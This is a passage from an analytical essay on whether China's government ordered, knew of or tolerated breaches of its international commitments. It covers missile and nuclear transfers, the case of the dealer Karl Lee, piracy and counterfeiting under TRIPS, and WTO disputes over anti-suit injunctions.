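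China gave its most dangerous help to Pakistan. According to Lincy (2021) in *Hearing on “China’s Nuclear Forces”*, it provided the complete design of a tested nuclear weapon in the early 1980s, weapon-grade uranium for it, and help with centrifuges for enriching uranium. In 1988 China also supplied Saudi Arabia with 36 DF-3 missiles, a type that carried nuclear warheads in China's own arsenal and could fly more than 1,500 miles. The seller was Poly Technologies, a firm that a department of the army and a state investment company had set up four years earlier. Chinese military personnel went with the missiles to help with maintenance and training, so the government had clearly approved the sale.

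The Chinese government ordered these transfers, but it is hard to call them breaches. China made its first, tentative promise to restrain missile exports only in November 1991, and it did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until March 1992. The transfers that outsiders can most confidently trace to the government therefore broke no promise it had made at the time.

China's sales of the M-11 short-range missile to Pakistan overlapped with its first promises. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that the United States found in 1991 and again in 1993 that China had sent Pakistan M-11 components contrary to international guidelines. By the second finding, China had said it would follow those guidelines. Lincy names the exporter as China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, which sells missiles abroad for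 other state-owned firms. Of the transfers in this history, this one is the most likely to have been a breach ordered by the state, although the evidence for an order is limited to the seller's identity and the nature of the goods. American officials said in 1993 that they had conclusive evidence of missile-related items but not of a complete missile.

### Promises of unequal weight

The commitments that China went on to make differ greatly in legal force.

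| Commitment | Date | Legal weight | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1992 | Binding treaty | Do not help states without nuclear weapons to make them; require safeguards on nuclear exports |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1737 | 2006 | Binding decision | Prevent transfers from one's territory that could help Iran develop means of delivering nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group membership | 2004 | Political commitment | Do not sell reactors to countries that lack safeguards on all their nuclear sites |
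| Statement on Pakistan's nuclear programme | 1996 | Political commitment | Do not assist nuclear facilities that lack safeguards |
| Promise to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime | 1991–92, renewed in 1994 and 2000 | Political commitment by a non-member | Restrain exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km, and of their parts |

The missile promise is the weakest because the Missile Technology Control Regime is a set of voluntary guidelines with no legal authority even over its members, and China is not a member. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) shows that it was also unclear what China had promised. A 1996 State Department fact sheet said that China would follow both the guidelines and the attached list of controlled items. But a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress the promise covered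 the guidelines and not the list. Without the list, China could decide for itself which gyroscopes and alloys counted as missile parts.

Resolution 1737 dealt with the same subject much more forcefully, at least for exports to Iran. It required states to prevent certain transfers from their territory, so a private dealer's shipment could put China in breach, just as a private workshop's CFC-11 could.

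China and the United States disagree about what China's commitment to the Nuclear Suppliers Group allows. When China joined the group in 2004, it said it would keep serving the two reactors it had already agreed to build at Chashma in Pakistan, which does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear sites. In 2010 it announced two more there, arguing that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them, and in 2017 it agreed to build a fifth. The United States accepts only the first two. Chinese state firms have built these reactors openly, so nobody disputes who is responsible.

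### The ring magnets

In 1994 and 1995 the state-owned China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation shipped 5,000 ring magnets to the A. Q. Khan Research Laboratories, a Pakistani site outside international safeguards. Ring magnets steady the spinning parts of a centrifuge, and similar magnets are used in stereos and windscreen wipers. The order cost about $70,000. American newspapers exposed the sale in February 1996.

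American law required sanctions if the Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, determined that China had "willfully" exported sensitive nuclear technology. Chinese negotiators would neither confirm nor deny the sale, but said that any such deal would have been routine and of no interest to top officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* reports that Christopher found ample evidence of the sale but no proof that senior officials in Beijing had known of it. On 10 May the State Department announced that there would be no sanctions. The U.S. Senate's *Proliferation* (1997) quotes the department's spokesman, Nicholas Burns, as saying that senior Chinese policymakers "have assured us that they were unaware" of the transfer.

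This finding is poor evidence of what Beijing knew. The Clinton administration feared that sanctions would provoke retaliation against American companies, and it was days away from a separate decision on sanctions over pirated software and films. Eurasia Review's *China’s Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* reports that officials from the agencies responsible for trade and finance (the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the Trade Representative's office) argued that solid proof was lacking, while Defense Secretary William Perry disagreed. Both governments also stood to benefit from Chinese ignorance, because the word "willfully" let them avoid sanctions if Beijing claimed not to have known and Washington accepted the claim. Putnam describes negotiators who pass off a voluntary defection as involuntary, but the other side is usually less willing to believe them.

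The price supports the Chinese account, because few ministers hear about $70,000 orders, but the customer's identity counts against it. Lincy argues that a sale by a subsidiary of China's main nuclear corporation to a leading centre of Pakistan's weapons programme can only have been a knowing contribution to that programme. This argument is persuasive about the people who made the sale, but less so about the State Council. Still, the Chinese government had itself supplied Pakistan with a bomb design, so its nuclear industry had little reason to think it would object to the sale of magnets.

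Whether the sale of ring magnets broke the NPT was also disputed. China pointed out that the magnets were not on the "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards under the treaty. The United States conceded this but said that the sale violated the treaty's spirit. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* argued that the sale broke both the treaty's safeguards rule and its ban on helping other countries make nuclear weapons. Even if it did, state ownership alone would not make the company's sale an act of China.

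On 11 May 1996, without admitting anything, China pledged not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards. It also agreed to consultations on export controls, but the agreement had no enforcement procedures. According to WISE (1996), The Washington Times reported another secret sale to Pakistan within five months, this time of an industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment, citing a CIA memorandum. Burns replied that the United States did not conclude that China had violated its pledge. In April 1997, a Senate subcommittee listed the furnace among ten Chinese cases from 1992 to 1996. Washington had imposed sanctions over only one of them, the M-11 components.

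The pledge nevertheless marked a change. China issued regulations on nuclear exports in September 1997 and on dual-use nuclear goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in June 1998. It also promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. China stood to gain from these steps, because American law required the president to give assurances about China's conduct before a 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement between the two countries could take effect. President Clinton sent Congress those assurances in January 1998. Over the following years, state companies largely stopped supplying nuclear equipment without safeguards, which suggests that Beijing could control its own exporters once it had enough reason to.

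### How export controls are meant to work

China published its missile export rules in August 2002, along with a list of controlled goods. *Bridging the gap* (Huang, 2012) describes the procedure. A registered exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce, attaching certificates that identify the buyer and the intended use. The ministry has 45 days to review the application and can consult the foreign ministry and the military. Exports with a significant effect on national security go to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. If the ministry grants a licence, it notifies customs officers, who check the goods against the licence before export. An exporter who wants to change the deal must apply again.

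A "catch-all" clause covers goods not on the list. It forbids exporters from selling any item that they know, or should know, the buyer will use in a programme for missiles or weapons of mass destruction.

This procedure controls only exporters who apply. A dealer who ships missile alloy as ordinary metal bypasses the Ministry of Commerce, and only customs officers, police or a foreign tip can stop the cargo. The Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* (2005) called enforcement the weakest link in the system. Customs had 46,000 officials for one of the world's longest borders. Their equipment varied widely, and Dandong, the main crossing to North Korea, lacked basic scanners for vehicles and large containers. Several agencies claimed overlapping powers to prosecute. Officials made little use of checks on buyers before or after a sale, and relied mainly on foreign intelligence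 to discover illegal sales. The catch-all clause may have conflicted with a 2004 law under which suspicion was not enough to block an export.

The Chinese authorities also took a narrow view of which goods had military uses, especially when judging sales to countries such as Iran. They published no figures for licences refused or violations prosecuted. In 2004 Beijing announced for the first time that companies, in this case two chemical firms, had broken the export rules, but it gave no details of the offences or penalties. In 2020 China adopted an overarching export control law, which did not by itself give customs more scanners or lead to more prosecutions. The separate rules on missile-related and other dual-use goods stayed in force under that law until new regulations replaced them in December 2024.

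### Karl Lee

Li Fangwei, a metals trader in the north-eastern port of Dalian who used the name Karl Lee, became the best known of the private dealers. He founded his first company, LIMMT, in 1998. American officials say that from the mid-2000s his companies sold Iran's missile makers gyroscopes and accelerometers for guidance, high-strength alloys, and graphite, which can withstand the heat in a rocket nozzle. The State Department concluded in 2019 that his supplies had made Iran's missiles more accurate, longer-ranged and more lethal.

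The United States first sanctioned LIMMT in 2004, and by 2014 it had sanctioned Lee or his companies 14 times. New York prosecutors indicted him in 2009 for misusing the city's banks. In April 2014 the US Department of Justice announced federal charges alleging that he had used front companies to make more than 165 dollar transactions worth about $8.5 million, and the State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. The charges remain allegations. Prosecutors could not reach his money in China, but US law allowed the government to take an equivalent sum from the accounts that foreign banks keep at American banks to handle dollars, and it seized $6.9 million this way.

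Lee mostly responded to new sanctions by setting up new companies. The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014), by two researchers at King's College London, matched the 26 company names in the federal indictment to 12 firms in Chinese records, all using one or both of the same two addresses. Confusion over the companies hampered both American and Chinese enforcement. American officials had several times asked China to act against companies that had closed or never existed.

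Beijing knew who Lee was, although mistaken names explain some of the delay. American diplomats first urged the Chinese government to act against him around 2006, according to The Daily Beast's *Tehran's Chinese Missile Man*. In 2008 the authorities apparently barred him from registering companies in his own name, after which he used the names of his mother and other relatives. If so, some Chinese office had identified him as a problem but chosen a restriction that was easy to evade. *The Chinese Phantom* (Giesen, Grüll and colleagues, 2023) reports that his name kept coming up at summits between the two countries and that at least one American president personally raised the matter with Beijing. China said it had conducted a complex investigation involving several departments, but The Diplomat found little or no enforcement in ten years.

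Lee was not hard to find either. Reuters (2014) reached him in February 2013, and he said that LIMMT had stopped selling to Iran after the American sanctions and that he now received only legitimate inquiries. After the 2014 charges, a foreign ministry spokesman, Qin Gang, said that China "resolutely opposes" the United States using its own laws to sanction Chinese citizens, and would "seriously deal" with anyone who broke Chinese law. Liu (2018), in *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, used Chinese court records and company registries to show that Lee was still active in China four years after the charges.

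Karl Lee may have gone to prison in 2019. Krzyzaniak (2023), in *Karl Lee's Network Lives On*, calls the evidence circumstantial, and it comes mainly from a German documentary. Lee's older brother told undercover reporters that he could not reach him. A neighbour said Lee was in jail. Someone added his arrest to his Chinese Wikipedia page, and the edit disappeared about half an hour later. American officials who had talked about him for years also stopped mentioning him. Lawfare's *Can the US Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* suggests his imprisonment was probably part of a secret deal between China and the United States.

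Lee's business seems to have continued without him. In 2023 American prosecutors charged an alleged employee of Sinotech Dalian, his graphite company, with supplying Iran between March 2019 and September 2022. The film crew found the company's factory deserted and the machinery rusting in August 2021, but a satellite image from that October shows a lorry beside the warehouse, and company records listed at least eight employees in 2023. Lee's younger brother, who owns 76 percent of the firm, reportedly said that it was still operating. The factory covers 80,000 square metres on the edge of a major city, so unlike the CFC-11 workshops, it cannot move when inspectors are due.

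### The position in 2026

The US government now reports that Beijing has ended its direct involvement in spreading nuclear technology and transferring complete missile systems. The Congressional Research Service adds, in a briefing updated in May 2026, that Chinese companies and individuals still sell related goods, particularly to Iran and North Korea. In April 2026 the State Department said that entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of equipment and technology used in its ballistic missile programme.

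The United States raised a number of missile-related cases with Beijing in 2022. The State Department reported in 2023 that most remained unresolved despite requests to investigate. The 2024 and 2025 editions of its report do not discuss Chinese missile transfers, so it is unclear whether China has since settled any of those cases.

The division between a reformed state and unruly private dealers is less clear than the official summary implies. In 2017 the US Treasury sanctioned Wuhan Sanjiang, part of a state-owned missile manufacturer, for selling more than $1 million worth of gyrocompasses and sensors to Iran's military electronics maker. In 2011 the company had also exported lorries to North Korea, listed on a shipping document as "off-road trucks", and North Korea turned them into missile launchers. An unnamed White House official called the lorry exports "poor performance" in enforcing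 sanctions rather than "willful proliferation". Saudi Arabia reportedly received a more advanced Chinese missile, the DF-21, in 2007. China has not confirmed the transfer, but Lincy notes that it could not have happened without the state. If it did happen, Beijing was still ordering sales contrary to its missile promises sixteen years after it made the first one.

### When inaction becomes a choice

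In 2017, Vann Van Diepen, who had worked on non-proliferation at the State Department, made an argument that did not depend on evidence of state orders. He told Politico that even if the state did not sponsor the transfers, China had not devoted the "priority, effort, or resources" needed to stop them. When that continues for 20 years, he said, "even when they have been criticized, over time it becomes a choice", according to the fuller quotation in The Washington Times (2021).

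The argument that a government lacks the capacity to enforce its rules depends on how long the problem has lasted. A government cannot train a corps of customs officers in the year it adopts its first export rules, so a lack of capacity at the start is not a policy choice. After two decades, a shortage of inspectors is partly the result of how the government has spent its money.

But the trade's duration alone does not show that China's government chose to allow it, since many kinds of smuggling persist for decades in countries that fight them hard. China has a long border and many exporters, and many of the goods are ordinary. UN investigators traced components in North Korean missile debris to Chinese companies, one of which had apparently sold them through an electronics market. Many such parts fall below the technical thresholds in export control lists, so selling them may be legal unless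 the seller has reason to know where they are going. An article in The Diplomat that criticized China's record said that its authorities could not educate exporters effectively without outside help.

In Defense Priorities' *China’s missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says* (2026), the China specialist Lyle Goldstein says Beijing has seemed nervous about this kind of cooperation, and he thinks many transfers may be illicit or lack its approval. That is another good reason to doubt that Beijing orders the sales, but it does not explain why Beijing so rarely punishes them.

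Individual cases are more informative than the twenty-year average. Lee's name and city were known, he had a large factory, and American officials complained about him for more than a decade. Sihai Cheng, another dealer, supplied thousands of items, including hundreds of American-made pressure sensors for centrifuges, to a firm in Iran's enrichment programme between 2005 and 2012. British police arrested Cheng in London in 2014, and an American court later sentenced him to nine years. China took no action against Cheng or the others involved, and its officials reportedly objected to American enforcement against Chinese nationals. Arresting one identified trader takes very little administrative capacity, far less than China showed in its campaign against CFC-11.

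China's main defence is that the United States has no legal right to punish Chinese citizens for trading with Iran. Many governments share this objection to American sanctions, and arresting Lee at Washington's request might have looked like conceding that right. But Beijing could have rejected American jurisdiction and still prosecuted Lee under its own 2002 missile regulations, or acted on its duty under Resolution 1737 to prevent such transfers. It could also have published the findings of the investigation it said it had conducted.

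Van Diepen's conclusion therefore holds for dealers like Lee, whom Beijing could identify and reach. Lee's trade fits the definition of a tolerated breach from about 2008 until at least 2018. If he did go to prison in 2019, Beijing's earlier inaction looks more like a choice, since nothing suggests that he had become easier to catch. The conclusion is much weaker for the thousands of small sales of unlisted parts, because Beijing may not know who the sellers are, and they may not know who the final buyer is.

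### The five questions from 1979 to 2026

The State Council gave the instructions in 1979, and state bodies ran the sales that followed. It is not known who approved the sale of the ring magnets. There is no evidence that Beijing directed Lee or Cheng, and American intelligence agencies never claimed that Beijing directed every dealer. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told senators in 2002 that Chinese firms sometimes acted on their own, but that in some instances their activities "are condoned by the government".

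Over time, the evidence that Beijing knew about the exports has grown stronger, while the evidence that it ordered them has grown weaker. In 1996 Beijing could plausibly deny knowing about one small sale. By the following decade American diplomats were sending it lists of names. The Congressional Research Service (2021) quotes an American complaint that China had "ample actionable information" about activities on its territory that the UN prohibits, but "has chosen not to act". The United States is an interested party, and some of the names were wrong. Still, a correct personal name is enough to begin an investigation, even if the company name given with it is wrong.

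The sales of the 1980s earned the Chinese government foreign currency, but the profits later went to private dealers. Lee's network reportedly earned $10 million from Iran between 2009 and 2013, a large sum for a trader but insignificant to the Chinese treasury. Beijing may have gained in other ways. Critics in Washington believe that it used weapons exports as leverage over American arms sales to Taiwan, and Chinese officials have in the past refused to meet American officials on export controls after sales to Taiwan. Unresolved cases would be useful in this kind of bargaining, though no document shows that Beijing kept them open for that purpose.

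Lee used shell companies and relatives' names to hide, mainly from American banks and regulators. His factory had a website and advertised for staff, which suggests he did not fear the Chinese police. The Chinese state also concealed information when it blocked the release of a UN report in 2011 on North Korea's uranium enrichment and compliance with UN resolutions. That shielded North Korea as well as Chinese traders, so it is only modest evidence of official complicity.

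Exposure had the most effect on state companies. After the ring-magnet affair, China issued regulations, joined the suppliers' group and largely ended nuclear exports without safeguards. The United States offered nuclear cooperation as an inducement. When private dealers were exposed, China issued denials, protested American sanctions and perhaps imprisoned one dealer without announcing it, but the shipments continued.

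## Piracy and counterfeiting under China's WTO commitments

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it became bound by the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which requires it to act against piracy and counterfeiting. Pirates copy films, books or software without the copyright owner's permission, and counterfeiters put another firm's trademark on goods. Beijing could have stopped Karl Lee by arresting him, but pirates and counterfeiters are harder to stop because there are so many of them and some Chinese local governments rely on them for jobs. A government that thinks another has broken TRIPS can take the dispute to a panel of trade experts.

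The United States filed a WTO complaint in 2007, mainly over China's leniency towards small-scale infringers, and lost on that point. The European Union filed one in 2022 over orders from Chinese judges and won on appeal.

### What TRIPS asks of a government

Article 41 of the WTO's *TRIPS Agreement* requires each government to provide procedures that permit "effective action" against any infringement of the intellectual property rights it covers, with remedies that work quickly and deter further infringements. Article 61 requires criminal penalties at least for wilful counterfeiting or piracy "on a commercial scale". But under Article 41.5, a government need not set up special courts for intellectual property or devote any particular share of its law enforcement budget to such cases.

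TRIPS therefore regulates the enforcement measures a government makes available, not how much piracy takes place. Unlike a hidden CFC-11 workshop under the Montreal Protocol, a hidden workshop that presses pirated discs does not by itself put China in breach, however many it sells. A complaining government has to show a fault in China's laws, procedures or penalties. Chayes and Chayes would treat a shortage of police as an explanation for a breach, but under Article 41.5 it may mean there was no breach.

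### How local protection works

Mertha (2006), in *Testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described places whose whole economy may depend on counterfeiting. He had written a book on the subject after years of fieldwork and hundreds of interviews, according to Halbert's review of *The Politics of Piracy*. A county government there wants the factories open because they provide jobs and social stability, and it sometimes owns them. It also has authority over the local court. Legally, anything a county government or court does to shield a counterfeiter is China's own conduct.

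Copyright enforcement was weak because the offices responsible for it had few staff and little independence. In 1999 China had 200 people working full-time on administering copyright, one for every six million citizens. In each province, the copyright office was part of the press and publications administration, which controlled its staff and budget, and it could not approach the provincial government directly. Below the provincial level, a single office might handle copyright, radio, film and sport.

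Trademark owners could turn to two much larger agencies. The Administration for Industry and Commerce registered businesses and policed trademarks, so it collected fees from the same firms it was supposed to close. Raids were expensive and sometimes dangerous, and the Administration often left counterfeiters alone. Around 1994 a rival agency responsible for product quality began raiding counterfeiters too, on the ground that fakes were substandard goods. Both agencies earned substantial income from fines, which they could legally keep until 1999. Foreign brand owners also paid for overtime and vehicles, and sometimes paid bribes. Competition between the agencies led to more raids, but there were still too few.

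It also gave officials a reason to fine counterfeiters without putting them out of business. A counterfeiter in prison pays no more fees or fines, and a case that an agency handed to the police no longer counted in its own enforcement statistics. The police saw counterfeiting as extra work with no extra budget. One investigator told Mertha that the police would send prosecutors a case only if a conviction was at least 95 percent certain. Prosecutors guarded their success rates just as carefully. By the time a rejected case got back to the agency, it was often too cold to pursue.

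One American company carried out 500 to 600 enforcement actions in China in 2001. About half qualified for criminal prosecution, but only a dozen of those, roughly 4 percent, led to one. Most of those convicted seem to have come from other parts of the country, since locals were harder to prosecute. The other sellers faced fines, which they kept small by holding little stock. Like the foam makers, they could treat a fine as a business cost.

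Most of these figures come from unnamed companies and investigators who wanted tougher enforcement. The account is still persuasive because it explains why enforcement improved more for trademarks, where two agencies competed for fines, than for copyright, which one weak office handled. A general lack of will cannot explain that difference.

*Piracy and the state* (Dimitrov, 2009) examined customs, courts, administrative agencies and criminal enforcement. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research programme, it found that China had the world's highest levels of piracy and counterfeiting and also the most enforcement per head. Most of that enforcement was so low in quality that it helped the offences continue. Patents received fewer but better enforcement actions. A count of raids is poor evidence that a government is trying to stop the trade, because officials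 can raid the same stall ten times and collect ten small fines without closing it.

The finding also suggests that a lack of money alone doesn't explain the weak enforcement, since China was already spending heavily. According to Mertha, most of Beijing's leaders wanted to protect intellectual property, if only for China's own benefit, but they could sustain only two or three major campaigns at a time. Mertha used this limit to explain why a state that regulated births among 1.3 billion people failed to suppress pirated discs. The comparison supports both sides of the argument, because leaders' attention is limited, but the birth policy shows that they could enforce rules in every village when a goal mattered enough to them.

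### The American case

Chinese law treated piracy and counterfeiting as crimes only above certain thresholds. Depending on the offence, these included profits of 20,000 yuan, sales of 50,000 yuan (about $6,000) or 500 illegal copies. Infringers below the thresholds faced administrative penalties at most. The United States argued that a dealer with 499 pirated discs was plainly in business, and that the thresholds gave such dealers a safe harbour in breach of Article 61.

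The result depended on the meaning of "commercial scale". The United States wanted it to cover all commercial activity, while China wanted it to cover only activity of "a significant magnitude", close to industrial production. In *China – Measures Affecting the Protection and Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (2009), the WTO panel adopted neither reading and defined the term as the magnitude of typical or usual commercial activity for a given product in a given market. Under this definition, 499 copies might be a large business in specialised engineering software but a trivial one in film discs.

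The American lawyers now had to show what was typical for some product in China, and that the thresholds were set higher. They offered a San Francisco newspaper article about a wholesale mall with 30,000 stores, a consultant's estimate that China's ten largest retailers held less than 2 percent of the market, and a magazine article about another mall. The panel found this evidence "too little and too random". It gave no weight to further press reports on the price and availability of fakes.

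American trade associations had also compiled a record of raids on shops, some of which yielded as few as five discs. But nobody can tell from the stock on a shelf how much a shop sells in a year. The associations also used their data to argue that pirates adjusted their stock to the law. China had cut one threshold from 1,000 copies to 500, and about the same proportion of seizures fell below the new limit after the change as had fallen below the old one before it. The panel found that a similar, though somewhat smaller, share of the earlier seizures had already been below 500 copies, when that number had no legal significance. Mertha's sellers may well have kept their stock low to limit their fines, but small shops keep little stock whatever the law says.

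China's economic census supplied the only systematic figures. Sales of 50,000 yuan were 0.84 percent of the average Chinese retail business's annual revenue, which makes the threshold look very low. But they were 29 percent of the annual revenue of the average household retailer, the smallest kind of business in the census. A household retailer of that size, selling only fakes, could trade for about three and a half months before reaching the threshold. The panel found the census too general to decide the point because it did not break down its figures by product.

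The panel therefore held only that the United States had not proved China's thresholds unlawful. The United States had better evidence among its exhibits on other points, including a market study of film and home entertainment in China and price data from Nintendo. But its lawyers did not cite these exhibits on this point, and the panel refused to search the exhibits on their behalf. China had contributed to the lack of evidence by declining a formal American request for information before the case. It replied that the relevant material was available on official websites and in newspapers and magazines.

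The United States did succeed against two written rules. Article 4 of China's Copyright Law denied copyright protection to works whose publication or distribution was illegal, so a studio could not use copyright to stop people copying a film that the censors had banned. The panel needed no market data to find a breach, because the wording of the law itself violated China's obligations. The other rule allowed customs officers to destroy confiscated infringing goods only after considering other uses, including auctioning counterfeits with the trademark removed. The panel held that merely removing the trademark was not enough to allow the sale. The customs ruling was a narrow victory, because the TRIPS rule covers only imports and most foreign complaints were about fakes that China exported.

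Both governments accepted the report in March 2009, and each said the report supported its position, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report on China IP Protection* (2009).

### Proving that weak enforcement is a breach

The panel ruled only on which acts a government must make criminal, and stated that it had made no finding on any duty to prosecute. The United States had not claimed that China must prosecute every commercial pirate. Other governments in the case went further. Australia argued that Article 61 obliges a state to prosecute and punish actively. Canada argued that the quantity of fakes made in China and exported from it proved that Chinese remedies did not deter anyone, contrary to Article 41. Argentina anticipated this kind of argument and pointed out that Article 41.5 makes the duty relative. The panel considered it unnecessary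 to decide these points, so the case did not settle whether persistently weak enforcement can itself break the treaty.

A government that wanted to test the question would need different evidence. It could choose one product in one city, measure the usual size of a business there, give the authorities complete files on a hundred sellers above that size, and record what happened to each. The American company's dozen prosecutions are evidence of this kind. China could reply that Article 41.5 lets it use its police elsewhere. That reply is reasonable if the police lack time, but much less convincing if the agencies keep cases to collect the fines, because more staff would not solve that problem.

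### Chinese court orders against foreign lawsuits

A phone cannot connect to a mobile network without using inventions that are part of the technical standard. Companies that own these "standard-essential" patents promise to license them on fair terms, but they often disagree with phone makers about the price. A patent owner's main threat is to sue in several countries. An anti-suit injunction is a court order that removes this threat by forbidding a party to start or continue a lawsuit elsewhere, or to enforce a foreign judgment.

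In August 2020 China's Supreme People's Court ruled that Chinese courts could issue anti-suit injunctions and back them with fines of 1 million yuan a day, as China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU’s Loss Regarding China’s Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025) reports. Other Chinese courts followed. The European Union challenged five injunctions that Huawei, ZTE, OPPO, Xiaomi and Samsung had won against patent owners, as well as the general policy it believed lay behind them.

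No document set out this policy, so the European Union first had to prove that it existed. China replied that there were only ordinary laws and individual decisions, and that grouping them under one name added nothing. The panel, which reported in February 2025, concluded that an unwritten rule existed. The later arbitration award, *China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (2025), describes the panel's reasoning. The evidence included the five decisions, the Supreme People's Court's promotion of the policy, and an endorsement from the standing committee of China's legislature. The panel also found that companies and officials had come to expect these injunctions in patent cases, that the policy was meant for Chinese courts in general, and that it was very likely to continue.

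The WTO panel rejected most of the European Union's claims. It found that TRIPS required China to protect patents within its own legal system, but did not forbid measures that hindered patent owners in other countries' courts. China lost only on transparency, because it had failed to publish the Xiaomi decision properly and to supply some of the information the European Union had requested.

The WTO's permanent appeals body stopped working in 2019, so the two sides had agreed to send any appeal to arbitration. On 21 July 2025, three arbitrators reversed the panel's main finding. They held that a government must carry out TRIPS without frustrating the systems other members use to protect intellectual property in their own territories (van Engelen and Vade, *WTO Arbitration*, 2026). According to China IPR's *The WTO’s Arbitral Decision on Chinese SEP Practices in DS 611* (2025), they also found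 that the policy made phone makers less likely to face infringement suits abroad and made it harder for patent owners to agree acceptable licences. GreyB's *EU v China* (2026) lists breaches of the articles on patent owners' exclusive rights and on licensing, as well as the transparency breach.

South Centre's *WTO Arbitration on China’s Standard Patents Policy Threatens TRIPS Balance* (2026) argues that the ruling departs from the established reading of the treaty and leaves governments too little freedom over their own policies. Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* suggests that the ruling could also prevent German, British and American judges from issuing similar orders.

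### Did Beijing order this breach?

The injunctions were court orders, so they were plainly acts of the Chinese state. It is harder to say whether they also count as instructions from the central government. Judges issued them at the request of companies, and no evidence has emerged that an official told any judge how to rule. In a country with independent courts, that would be a strong reason not to call the injunctions ordered. But the Supreme People's Court also manages judicial policy for the whole country, through formal interpretations and model cases, and the legislature's standing committee had endorsed this policy. The central authorities chose and promoted the policy, which fits the definition of an ordered breach.

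This does not show that China cheated, because a government can order a breach without knowing that it is one. When the Supreme People's Court adopted the policy, no ruling had established that TRIPS protects patent owners against interference with their lawsuits abroad. Three WTO panellists who studied the question for two years concluded that it does not. Ambiguous treaty language, one of the causes that Chayes and Chayes listed, explains this case far better than it explains the missile sales.

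China's reaction to the award supports the view that the central authorities were in control. China told the WTO that on 23 September 2025, nine weeks after the award, the Supreme People's Court issued a notice withdrawing the policy. China could not have withdrawn the policy if it had consisted only of unconnected decisions by individual judges.

It is less certain how complete the withdrawal is. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) says that ordinary searches of the court's website in April 2026 did not turn up the notice, although the European Commission had reported that it was accessible online from abroad. The paper reports no known new injunctions of this kind since the ruling, but court publications continued to set out the legal test for granting them and to treat them as legitimate. Chinese judges may want to keep the option open because European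 courts have begun issuing their own orders to protect their cases from foreign interference.

### Reforms and the position in 2026

In 2010 China amended both of the texts that the United States had successfully challenged. In 2014 it opened specialised intellectual property courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and since 2019 a tribunal within the Supreme People's Court has heard patent appeals from the whole country. Amendments to the trademark law in 2019, and to the patent and copyright laws with effect from 2021, allow judges to award punitive damages of up to five times the owner's loss in serious, deliberate cases.

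These reforms address two of the weaknesses that Mertha described: the courts' dependence on local governments and the small penalties. They help most in disputes between established companies. Punitive damages do little to deter a seller with no assets and two weeks' stock. China's 2018 merger of the two rival agencies into a single market regulator may have made matters worse, because it ended the competition that Mertha credited with increasing the number of raids.

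The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) keeps China on its Priority Watch List in the *2026 Special 301 Report* and describes the pace of reform in 2025 as slow. Goods from China and Hong Kong made up more than 87 percent of the value of the counterfeit and pirated goods that American customs officers seized in the 2025 financial year. Counterfeiting has increased as China's economy has weakened, and much of it has moved online. Sellers use small parcels, keep little stock and attach labels just before the final sale, adapting the tactic Mertha described in 2006 to e-commerce. USTR also finds that no one in the central government coordinates enforcement against counterfeit medicines, and that local officials have wide discretion to let exporters of unapproved drugs escape liability.

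USTR speaks for American rights holders and relies heavily on their complaints. The seizure figure measures what American officers catch, not how much China makes. USTR's report also covers broader grievances, including theft of trade secrets by hacking. In October 2025 USTR opened an investigation into whether China has kept the intellectual property promises in its January 2020 trade agreement with the United States. The report already concludes that China has carried out a number of them only partly or not at all.

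In its *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement*, the IIPA, an alliance of American copyright industries, complains of long court delays and weak deterrence, but it names restrictions on market access as the main cause of piracy. Beijing limits the distribution of foreign digital content, and viewers who cannot buy a film legally turn to pirates. If this is right, central policy creates much of the demand for the piracy that enforcement officers are supposed to suppress.

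In its current complaint, the European Union accuses China of letting its courts set worldwide licence terms for patents, including royalties on patents from other countries, without both parties' consent. In March 2026, the WTO established a panel to hear the case.

### The five questions, for the factories and for the courts

China's laws banned piracy and counterfeiting, and no instruction to break them has come to light. Local officials may have ordered violations at factories their county owned. The injunction policy, by contrast, came from the top of the court system.

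Beijing cannot claim to be unaware of piracy or counterfeiting. Washington has complained about piracy since the early 1990s, and Mertha observed that this pressure changed China's laws but did little for enforcement. Van Diepen argues that long inaction becomes a choice. That argument is weaker here because closing a county's main employer is far harder than arresting a missile dealer, but it still has some force because China's leaders have ranked this problem below others for three decades. Piracy and counterfeiting are best described as a failure of enforcement by the central government and toleration by local governments, though no panel has found that the weak enforcement itself broke TRIPS.

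Counterfeiting benefited factory owners, workers, shoppers, local governments and the agencies funded by fines. It hurt Chinese companies with their own brands, which gives Beijing a reason to want it stopped. Four of the five companies that won the disputed injunctions were Chinese, so the injunction policy helped national champions. The fifth, Samsung, is Korean, and the panel found no proof that the courts had been biased.

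Counterfeiters hid from inspectors, and agencies kept cases from the police. The central government withheld information in both WTO disputes, which was itself a breach in the European case and probably helped China's defence in the American one.

China rewrote its written rules after losing WTO disputes over them, and its highest court withdrew the injunction policy within weeks of China's loss on that issue. The central government can make such changes whenever the breach is its own act. Ending counterfeiting would require thousands of local officials to give up jobs, fees and fines, which they have not done in the twenty-five years since China joined the WTO.

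## Commercial hacking after the 2015 pledge by Obama and Xi

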